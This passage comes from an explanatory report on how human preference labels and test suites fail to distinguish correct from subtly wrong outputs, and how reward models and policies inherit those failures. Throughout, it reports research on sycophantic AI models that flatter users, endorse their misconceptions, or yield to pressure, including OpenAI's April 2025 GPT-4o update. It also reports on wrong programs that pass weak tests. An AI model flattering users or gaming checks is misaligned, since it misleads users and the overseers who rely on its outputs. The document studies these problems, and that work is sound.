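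These ties are transitive, unlike those between Luce's cups of coffee, as long as each test gives the same result every time. A test suite therefore sorts programs into true indistinguishability classes. A suite of $k$ tests can produce up to $2^k$ patterns of passes and failures, but an all-or-nothing reward distinguishes only programs that pass every test from programs that fail at least one.

More tests can split these classes further, though some tests add nothing. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) works out how many tests are enough to separate a given collection of wrong programs. The results can be put in a table with a row for each program, a column for each test, and a 1 wherever a program fails. If the third column is the sum of the first two, the third test reveals nothing new about these programs. The table's rank, which is the largest number of columns in which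 none is a weighted sum of the others, is enough tests. The calculation only covers errors already in the collection, so a new kind of error may still pass.

Small test suites let wrong programs through. On *OJBench* (2025), a set of competition problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew, so some wrong programs had passed the smaller suites. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added machine-written tests to 257 problems, which reduced the share of incorrect solutions that passed on 120 of them. For one problem, the new tests caught 26 incorrect solutions that had passed before. Three solutions labeled correct also failed the new tests, and manual inspection confirmed that those labels were wrong.

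Everyday software often has fewer tests than competition problems do. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) describes an incorrect repair to a function that reads numbers. The repair treated every number as a decimal, but it passed the relevant tests because they only checked decimals such as 4.5.

Even a large test suite can miss a whole type of flaw if nobody wrote tests for it. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites BaxBench, a benchmark of AI-written server programs, where attackers could exploit roughly half of the programs that worked correctly. A suite that tests only whether the programs work would give the secure and insecure ones the same score.

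Security tests can fill this gap, but they sometimes fail secure code or pass insecure code. *AuraForge* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to write secure code, examined 136 wrong verdicts from human-written security tests and 43 from machine-written ones. The human-written tests failed secure code 106 times, in some cases because they also required behaviour unrelated to security, and passed insecure code 30 times. The machine-written tests failed secure code 18 times and passed insecure code 25 times. Half of those 18 failures came from time or memory limits that even the original developers' fix sometimes exceeded.

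## What decides the choice when raters miss the difference that matters?

Two outputs that look equally accurate usually still differ in length, layout and tone. In the Suez example, a rater who doesn't look up the date is choosing between a plain sentence and a fluent paragraph, and is unlikely to pick at random.

A leaning that raters share doesn't cancel out across labels the way random guesses do. If 60% of the raters who miss a difference choose the longer answer, the labels show a preference for length, and collecting more labels only makes that preference look more certain. A feature that predicts the labels this way without making an output better is called a spurious feature.

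Raters who miss an error can also outvote those who notice it if they share a preference, such as for longer answers. Suppose raters who notice the error always choose the correct answer, and those who miss it choose the longer, wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer then wins a majority if fewer than one in six raters notice the error. If those who miss it choose the wrong answer 75% of the time, it wins if fewer than one in three notice.

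### Confident answers seem to contain fewer errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested which errors affect people's ratings and whether tone changes the errors people report. They first collected 900 outputs, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers marked whether each output contained any of ten types of error. A second group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

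The researchers then predicted the score from the marked errors using Lasso regression, which drops error types that add little to the prediction. Six of the ten types lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request) lowered it much less. The other four types each appeared in under 1% of outputs, so the experiment can't show whether raters care about them.

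An overall score therefore gives too little weight to factual errors, even when other crowd workers can find them. The calculation did not include errors that no crowd worker marked.

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had five models write 1,500 outputs, some of them under hidden instructions about style. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowd workers again marked errors. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay rates, they typically spent under three minutes on a pair of outputs. The researchers checked about 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates.

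| Style instruction | Outputs in which crowd workers reported a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers reported factual errors in three times as many cautious outputs as assertive ones, while the researchers found errors in half as many cautious outputs as assertive ones. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Inconsistency followed a similar pattern. Complex language barely changed how often crowd workers reported factual errors, but it made them miss repetition, which they reported in 3% of complex outputs and the researchers found in 15%.

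The researchers' percentages are rough because they come from about 60 outputs per style. They match 14 errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing and may have applied a stricter standard than the crowd workers did. But a stricter standard alone would not explain why the two groups differed by 22 percentage points on assertive outputs and only 5 on cautious ones.

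General impressions also affected the error reports. When Hosking and colleagues paired an output with the wrong prompt, crowd workers marked it as less factual, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the prompt.

### How strongly do length and formatting pull?

To isolate the pull of style, researchers need pairs with the same content. Real votes rarely provide such pairs, so most studies adjust for content statistically. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much each feature moved the vote when everything else they measured was equal. Their estimates imply the following choices for a user with average tastes:

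| Difference between the answers | Users choose the first answer |
|---|---|
| First scores 7 for accuracy, second scores 3 | 73% |
| First is one standard deviation longer | 60% |
| First scores 10 for accuracy, second scores 7 | 57% |
| First has a table | 54% |
| First has emoji | 52% |
| First hedges tentatively | 48% |

The spread of lengths in the sample suggests that one standard deviation is roughly a threefold difference in length. By these estimates, a longer answer that scores 7 for accuracy would beat a shorter one with a perfect score slightly more than half the time, although serious errors still outweigh length.

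Users disagree about some features more than others. By the same estimates, 46% of users dislike emoji and 42% prefer an answer without a table, so opposing preferences partly cancel when developers pool many raters' labels. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, so the preference for longer answers mostly remains.

Some of that preference may be for useful detail that an accuracy score doesn't measure. The scores are also imperfect. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second model rescore a sample, the two models placed about 81% of answers in the same band of low, middle or high accuracy.

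Formatting has a modest effect on votes in French too. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison website backed by the French government. After adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for other style features, they found that a standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, and more varied vocabulary raised them by 17%. Those increases would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 53% and 54%, respectively.

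Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. It raised the odds by 16% when users voted after a single question but by only 3% when they had asked more than one, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. Users may rely less on bold text once they have read more, but they also chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, kept only pairs of answers that an automatic measure rated as similar in meaning. Style still predicted the choice in all three datasets, but the features that mattered differed between them. In one dataset, an authoritative tone made an answer slightly less likely to win. The pairs may still have differed in accuracy, because an answer with the wrong date can be similar in meaning to one with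 the right date.

The Arena votes and this result suggest a weaker preference for confidence than Hosking and colleagues found. In their second experiment, outputs that seemed more assertive tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), and the cautious outputs scored worst. However, the instruction to sound cautious was extreme, and the correlation can't show whether an assertive tone raised the scores or good answers seemed more assertive.

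*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports an experiment that changed only the author labels on stories, not the stories themselves. People judging how faithfully the stories reproduced a literary style chose the AI-written text 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5% when they were swapped. This shows that a cue outside the text can shift choices by almost 14 percentage points. Raters of preference pairs don't normally see who wrote an output, however, so the experiment doesn't measure how much such cues typically affect their choices.

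An answer's position on the screen has little effect on people's choices. On Compar:IA, the first answer won 49.9% of the votes that named a winner, and Fradkin and colleagues also found almost no effect. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025) reports a 57% to 43% split between two positions in a small check, but this could be due to chance. Users of both websites could declare a tie or leave without voting, so the votes may leave out many of the pairs where position would matter. Paid raters who are required to pick a winner can do neither, and position could still affect their choices on ties.

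### Can raters tell warmth from flattery?

Raters can usually tell whether an answer is warm or confident, but they have a harder time telling whether the warmth or confidence is deserved. Praise for a business plan is flattery if the model would have praised a bad plan just as much, and a confident answer is bluster if the model sounds equally sure when it is wrong. A rater who sees only one exchange cannot tell from the tone alone how the model would respond in those other cases.

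In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, for feedback on the same arguments, mathematical work and poems with and without a remark from the user. When the user said "I really like" the work, the feedback was more positive in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties. Someone who read only that feedback could not tell that it was more positive than it would have been without the remark.

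Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the model. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. A version told to put accuracy first ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version. A strongly sycophantic version, told to agree with the user, did so 9% of the time. People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the default and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly.

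This is only indirect evidence that people mistake flattery for good advice. The policy questions had no right answers, and the versions differed in tone as well as in how readily they agreed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, varied tone and agreement separately. They asked 804 people to imagine they had written a Reddit post about a personal dispute in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant read one AI reply that either took the writer's side or did not, in either a standard or a friendly, casual style. Participants rated the agreeing replies about 9% higher in quality, and the friendly style did not change their view of who was right.

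In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had told to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Quality ratings again differed by about 9%. People used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the agreeing chatbot as for the disagreeing one, though neither was impartial.

People may see disagreement as a sign of bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people in three experiments, with 3,285 participants in total, regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

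People who use both kinds of chatbot may still not notice the difference. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students repair faulty machine-learning programs, using a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions for one task and one that corrected them for another. The students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the other, yet they rated the two about equally helpful and reliable.

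When Bo and colleagues asked students how the chatbots differed, 12 had noticed nothing, five named things such as tone, formatting or depth of explanation, and only seven described anything related to excessive agreement. Some attributed the difference to how they had phrased their questions. The students did show some awareness, since they rated the correcting chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and felt that they had improved more with it. The sample is small, and the students were beginners with little knowledge for judging the advice.

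People have similar trouble judging how confident to be. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that the wording of uncertainty in a model's explanation can change how confident people are in the answer. This helps them only if the wording matches how likely the model is to be right. In an earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims using AI explanations or retrieved evidence. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.6 for both correct and wrong judgements.

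### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, after user tests had gone well, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. By that Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

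The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users. In such tests it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how people use the product. The results suggested that users liked the new model, and the company's automatic evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its changed tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, OpenAI's release process had no test for it, and the company decided to trust the users' response.

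User approval could not show whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering, because either change would raise it. A larger user test would have measured approval more precisely without resolving that ambiguity. The expert testers' impressions were relevant to the question, but OpenAI had no measurements to confirm them. The company later called its decision to launch "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other evaluations.

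The account is limited evidence about raters because OpenAI published no figures from the user test and described its explanation as an early assessment. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Some users may also have recognised the flattery and enjoyed it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user tests look good.

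### Isn't style part of quality?

A preference for clear writing is reasonable. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), readers who didn't know that AI was involved explained why they preferred the AI-written fact-checks. They liked the clear organisation, the calm tone and having the main point first, and complained that some human-written articles were scattered or put too much emphasis on the false claim. A fact-check is better when readers can follow it, so a label that rewards clarity is correct.

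Statistical adjustments for style can therefore remove real quality along with bias. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted Compar:IA's ranking of 116 models for formatting, the ratings of 87 models changed significantly. The adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven tests of the models' abilities, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance. One might expect it to agree more if users' taste for formatting were only a bias. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating bias from quality would take an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

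Style can be a clue to accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 19% of the outputs in complex language and 25% of those in simple language. If that difference is real, a rater with no time to check facts would do slightly better by trusting the complex outputs. Trusting assertive outputs would make the rater do worse.

Raters make a mistake when they use style to judge truth. Hosking and colleagues asked crowd workers whether an output contained a factual error, and an assertive tone should not affect the answer. In an ordinary preference pair, the rater makes a single choice that covers both truth and style. One rater may know that the Suez Canal did not open in 1896 and still prefer the more detailed paragraph that says it did, while another prefers it because the fluent writing made the date believable. Both give the same label, but the second rater would probably change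 their choice if they learned the correct date.

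## What does a reward model learn from pairs its raters could not separate?

Because labels don't record raters' reasons, a reward model fits a preference for length or tone just as it fits a preference for correct answers.

### From votes to margins

The best-fitting margin for a split vote follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. If a fraction $p$ of raters choose output A over output B, and the reward model gives A a margin of $m$, the average loss on the pair is

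$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - p$. The loss falls while the predicted probability $\sigma(m)$ is below $p$, rises once it is above $p$, and is lowest where the two match. Setting $\sigma(m) = p$ gives the best-fitting margin:

$$m^{*} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Raters who choose A | Best-fitting margin |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 53% | 0.12 |
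| 60% | 0.41 |
| 78% | 1.27 |
| 90% | 2.20 |

If 60% of raters who can't separate two answers choose the longer one, the reward model learns a margin of about 0.41 in favour of length. It also learns smaller biases that raters share, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) illustrates with a shift from 50% to 53%.

The rule also gives the margin when only some raters notice an error. Suppose again that those who miss it choose the longer, wrong answer 60% of the time. If 30% of raters notice the error, the correct answer gets 58% of the votes, and the reward model learns a margin of only 0.32 in its favour. If 10% notice, the correct answer gets 46%, and the reward model learns a margin of 0.16 in favour of the wrong answer.

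The estimated margin is typically off by about 0.2 with 100 labels and by about 0.02 with 10,000. As labels accumulate, the estimate therefore approaches zero for a pair where raters pick each output half the time, and 0.41 for a pair where they pick one output 60% of the time.

Most real pairs have only one label, so a reward model can average labels only across pairs it treats alike, such as those in which one answer is much longer. A reward model that memorises individual pairs loses this averaging and fits each label as if raters had agreed unanimously. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training tends to memorise wrong labels.

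*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) extends the rule from one pair to a whole type of pair, in which one answer agrees with a false view stated by the user and the other corrects it. Under ideal training with unlimited data, the average extra reward for agreeing equals the average of $\ln(p/(1-p))$ over such pairs, where $p$ is the share of raters who choose the agreeing answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) points out that in real training, a reward model may turn a modest bias in its training data into a stronger preference.

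### How ties dilute clear preferences

So far, the reward model could give each kind of pair its own margin. Now suppose that 70% of pairs are clear, with 90% of raters choosing the better output, and 30% are ties that raters settle by coin toss. If the reward model can't tell the two kinds apart, it can only fit the overall rate:

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

The reward model learns a margin of 1.27 for every pair. That is over 40% below the 2.20 that clear pairs should have, and tied pairs should have no margin.

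Coin tosses have the same effect as wrong labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the chance that the recorded label favours an output as

$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the rater's real preference favours it and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that something reverses the label. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the label carries no information, which is the case of a coin toss. Tossing a coin on 30% of pairs is therefore equivalent to reversing 15% of all labels, and putting $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.15$ into the formula gives 0.78 again.

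Dilution shrinks the margins between scores, but the better output still scores higher as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. A developer who checks only the ranking can therefore miss the dilution.

### Would raters notice if someone switched their choice?

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted a 2005 psychology experiment to test how firmly raters hold their preferences. In the original, people chose between two faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

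Wu recruited 50 people online. Each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After four of the 20 choices, Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed. Thirty-nine participants objected to none.

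One participant had to choose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant picked the one that traced the name to Venus, which shines brightly in the morning sky. The next page showed the other explanation, which said Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Language models, with some manual checking, sorted the justifications by which answer they described:

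| What the participant wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

Participants may miss a swap even when they can tell the two texts apart. The page showed only one answer, so they had to compare it with their memory of the other. About a third gave reasons that fit only their original choice, so they remembered something about the difference. Others may have suspected a fault in the website and not reported it. When responses to a final questionnaire are included, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

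The experiment suggests that many choices rest on preferences too weak for raters to defend a moment later. The 91% does not measure how many labels are wrong, because an ordinary labelling form stores the choice as soon as the rater makes it, and nobody swaps it afterwards.

The participants' original choices, which bear more directly on label quality, matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This rate alone can't show whether raters have a weak preference on every pair or a clear preference on a few pairs and none on the rest. Agreement would be about 56% if about 67% of raters favoured one answer in every pair, but also if raters all agreed on 12% of pairs and chose at random on the others.

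### The same test on AI judges

Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded. Each model compared 200 pairs and explained its choices. In a follow-up message, Wu thanked the model for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine of the models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. However, the models could see their earlier explanations, and some seem to have relied on them. When their first reply gave only a choice, without an explanation, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still rejected nearly every false claim.

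Models gave in to open pressure much more often than to a false claim. In the open-pressure condition, the message stated the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the thirteen models for which this condition ran properly.

Models accepted the false claim more readily when their first choice had disagreed with the human label, which Wu takes as a sign of a weak preference. An AI judge may therefore be easiest to sway on the pairs that people find hard. But developers don't normally argue with a judge while it labels a pair, so these rates don't measure how often AI labels are wrong.

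### Reward models trained on swapped labels

For the third experiment, Wu trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected outputs in a random share of them. Wu built one reward model on DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, and the other on Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion. Both scored 8,552 held-out pairs whose labels had not been swapped. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the human-chosen output higher.

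The average margin fell much faster than accuracy. Wu estimates that it halved once 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy fell as follows:

| Labels swapped | Fall in pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points, to chance |

The margin rule explains most of this. Accuracy depends only on which output scores higher, and random swaps don't change that until they reach half the labels. Under the rule, if 90% of raters prefer the same output in a pair, the margin halves when 19% of labels are wrong. For a very close pair, it halves when 25% are wrong. The smaller model's margin shrank slightly faster than the rule implies, and the larger model's shrank more slowly. Wu suggests that larger models may be less affected by noise, which matters because the reward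 models that companies use are larger still.

Accuracy can also stay almost the same while many rankings change. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ranked 11% of the held-out pairs in the opposite order from the version trained on intact labels. Its accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, so almost as many of these reversals were towards the human label as away from it.

A reward model trained with 50% of its labels swapped learns no preference from them and performs at chance. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports the same result for another Bradley–Terry reward model and attributes it to a single score having to fit contradictory labels.

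Scores became more closely tied to length as more labels were swapped. The correlation between an output's length and its reward was 0.16 with intact labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% swapped and 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50%, it fell to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together near zero, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. The rise up to 30% may have occurred because length is easier to learn than correctness and so can be learned from noisier labels. At 50%, the labels favoured long and short answers equally, so the remaining correlation probably came from the language model that Wu started with or from chance in training.

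To test whether smaller margins matter in use, Wu tried best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and the reward model trained on intact labels scored each reward model's picks. Its own picks scored 0.335 points higher than a random answer. The improvement was smaller for reward models trained with more swapped labels, and effectively zero when 50% of the labels were swapped.

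Every reward model nevertheless gave its picks higher scores as N grew. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, so a rising reward is no evidence of better answers. The judge in this experiment was also trained on human labels. If HH-RLHF's raters missed a kind of error, the judge could have missed it too, and the test would not reveal the loss in quality.

### Does it matter which labels are wrong?

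Wu also reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs by margin. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, the small-margin reversals changed the order of 40% of held-out pairs, compared with 23% for the large-margin reversals.

Wu's explanation is that close pairs supply a disproportionate share of what the reward model learns. The loss partly supports this, since a correct label raises the margin $m$ with a gradient of size $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 for a pair with no margin and only 0.1 for a pair with a margin of 2.20. But a reversed label on that second pair lowers the margin with a gradient of size 0.9, so one might expect reversed labels on clear pairs to do more damage.

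True ties can't explain the effect of reversing the close pairs either, because their labels are random and stay random when reversed. The close pairs in HH-RLHF probably contained real preferences that the reward model had learned only weakly, and reversing all of them at once taught it the opposite. This doesn't explain why reversing the clear pairs had so little effect, and the result needs to be replicated on other datasets.

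Errors in close pairs do little harm when they cancel out. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a public dataset whose labels show how much better one answer is than the other, on a seven-step scale with a tie in the middle. They moved labels one step up or down at random. Even with every label moved, the model scored 84.6% on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models rank the better answer higher, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. When they instead replaced labels with random ones, accuracy fell to 75.7% with half replaced and 53.2% with all replaced.

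The one-step errors that Afsharrad and colleagues call "systematic" were equally likely to move a rating up or down. An error could turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but could never reverse a preference. The experiment therefore shows that balanced errors are harmless in this setting, but not that a consistent bias, such as raters favouring longer answers, would be.

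Xu and colleagues tested errors that follow a pattern by reversing labels according to features of the pair, such as answer length, so that similar pairs tended to be wrong together. They then used DPO to train a language model with about a billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by a language model. Accuracy on clean pairs fell from 68.2% to 58.6% with 20% of labels reversed and to 51.9% with 40% reversed, which is almost chance even though most labels were still correct.

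Wu's smaller model lost 2.5 points with 20% of labels swapped at random, compared with nearly ten here. The comparison is rough because the models and datasets differ, but the smaller loss is consistent with the margin rule. When an error affects a whole group of similar pairs, the reward model has few correct examples in that group to offset it.

### Ambiguous pairs in a public dataset

Researchers have also looked for ambiguous pairs in existing data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a public reward model that OpenAssistant had trained partly on HH-RLHF. On 26% of the dataset's pairs, the model still gave the higher score to the output the human had rejected. On 8% of pairs, the version trained on HH-RLHF disagreed with the human even though an earlier version had agreed.

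Revel and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to ambiguous pairs. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark each output as helpful or not and harmless or not, and in 73% of pairs the marks gave no reason to prefer either output. When the researchers read pairs themselves, they often could not tell the outputs apart. The reward model also gave the two outputs in a pair very similar scores, so a small change could reverse their order. When another language model reworded a sample of the outputs while keeping their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%.

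The 73% probably overstates the number of ties, because two helpful answers get the same mark even if one is clearly better. Some of the disagreement may come from wrong human labels. When GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, it agreed with the human on only 34% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model ranked against the human, compared with 86% of the pairs that both versions ranked as the human did. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may have been right where the human was wrong, or they may have shared a bias. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that either the rater or the reward model can fail to tell similar outputs apart, and their data can't show which one failed.

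Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely between datasets. Pan and colleagues ran software that looks for suspicious labels and flagged 39% of samples in HH-RLHF, 48% in SHP, which also has human labels, and under 4% in HelpSteer. These percentages are not error rates for raters' choices. The number of HH-RLHF samples is exactly twice the number of training pairs, which suggests that the software assessed each output separately. A good answer can still be the worse of two, so assessing outputs separately does not show whether the rater chose correctly. The software may also flag labels on true ties, because raters choose between those outputs at random and nothing in the text predicts their choice.

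### Do reward models score equally good answers alike?

A reward model that had learned the right margins would give tied outputs nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs that most annotators had called a tie, converting each margin into the predicted chance that a rater would choose the higher-scoring output. For Skywork, a strong public reward model, this chance averaged 76% on the ties and 84% on pairs where annotators clearly agreed. By the margin rule, those figures correspond to margins of 1.15 and 1.66, so the ties received over two thirds of the margin of a clear preference.

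Zhang and colleagues' own Bradley–Terry models did better, averaging between 58% and 67% on ties. The measure always takes the higher-scoring output, so it can't fall below 50%, and even small random errors in the scores would push it up.

Part of the excess comes from how developers combine votes. If each of three raters has a 60% chance of choosing the longer answer, the majority chooses it 65% of the time, and the margin for length grows from 0.41 to 0.61. In one dataset, training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote made the reward model less decisive overall. The average fell from 66% to 58% on ties and from 79% to 67% on clear pairs.

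*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test for ties. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers has to be larger than the spread among the correct ones. The final score combines the two requirements.

Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "brown" 3.0. It passes both parts, because the correct answers differ by only 0.4 and the lower of them beats "brown" by 1.6. If "green" scored 3.4 instead, both correct answers would still outscore "brown", but "red" would beat "green" by 1.6 and "green" would beat "brown" by only 0.4. A policy trained on those scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "green".

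The leading models in the paper scored between 67% and 91% on this test, and the one with the best overall average on *RewardBench 2* scored 81%. Training data sometimes made a large difference. Reward models that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62% and 56% when trained on just one of two preference datasets, and 88% when trained on both. Ties scores were less closely related than most other scores to how well a reward model picked answers in best-of-N selection, but Malik and colleagues point out that none of the tasks in that comparison required the skill that Ties tests.

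The ties test covers only real ties, and it is obvious which answers are correct. Another part of *RewardBench 2* comes closer to testing false ties, since the reward model has to pick the one accurate answer out of four, and some of the wrong ones contain subtle errors. The best score on that part was 87%. Reward models were worse at rejecting errors that language models made naturally than errors that language models were told to make, so tests with planted errors may make a reward model look more reliable than it is.

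## What happens to a policy when its raters cannot see some differences?

If a reward model gives a correct answer and a subtly wrong one the same score, training on that score does not favour either. How often the trained policy produces each one then depends on how often the reference policy does.

### Why hidden errors keep their share

Take an indistinguishability class $C$ whose outputs all have the same reward, $r_C$. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, training multiplies the reference policy's probability for each of these outputs by the same factor, $\exp(r_C/\beta)/Z(x)$. The factor therefore cancels from the ratio between any two of them, $y$ and $y'$:

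$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y' \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)}$$

Training can make the whole class more or less common, but the proportions inside it stay as they were in the reference policy. The reason lies in the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_C \pi(C)\log\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)} + \sum_C \pi(C)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid C)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid C)\big)$$

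Moving probability between classes adds to the first sum but can raise the reward. Changing the mix within a class adds to the second sum without raising the reward, so the best policy keeps that mix unchanged.

Suppose the reference policy answers the Suez question correctly 30% of the time and gives a plausible wrong year, such as 1896, 20% of the time. The other 50% of its answers contain an error that any rater would see, such as placing the canal in Panama. Raters can't tell the correct answers from the plausible wrong ones, and they choose either over a visibly wrong answer 88% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 2. With β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an answer that looks right by $e^{2/0.5}$, or about 55:

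| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 59% |
| Subtly wrong | 20% | 39% |
| Visibly wrong | 50% | 2% |

Training nearly doubles the policy's accuracy, but it also nearly doubles the rate of errors that raters cannot see. The total error rate falls from 70% of answers to 41%, while the share of errors that raters can see falls from 71% to 4%. A rater who counted errors in the trained policy's answers would put the error rate at 2%.

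Stronger training doesn't help much. As β shrinks, the visible errors disappear and the policy's answers approach 60% correct and 40% subtly wrong, because 60% of the reference policy's good-looking answers were correct. More labels from the same raters don't raise this limit of 60% correct, but a better reference policy would, and so would labels that distinguish correct answers from subtly wrong ones.

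Best-of-N selection has the same limit. If the reference policy writes four answers, there is a 94% chance that at least one looks right. Picking at random among those that look right gives a correct answer 56% of the time and a subtly wrong one 38%.

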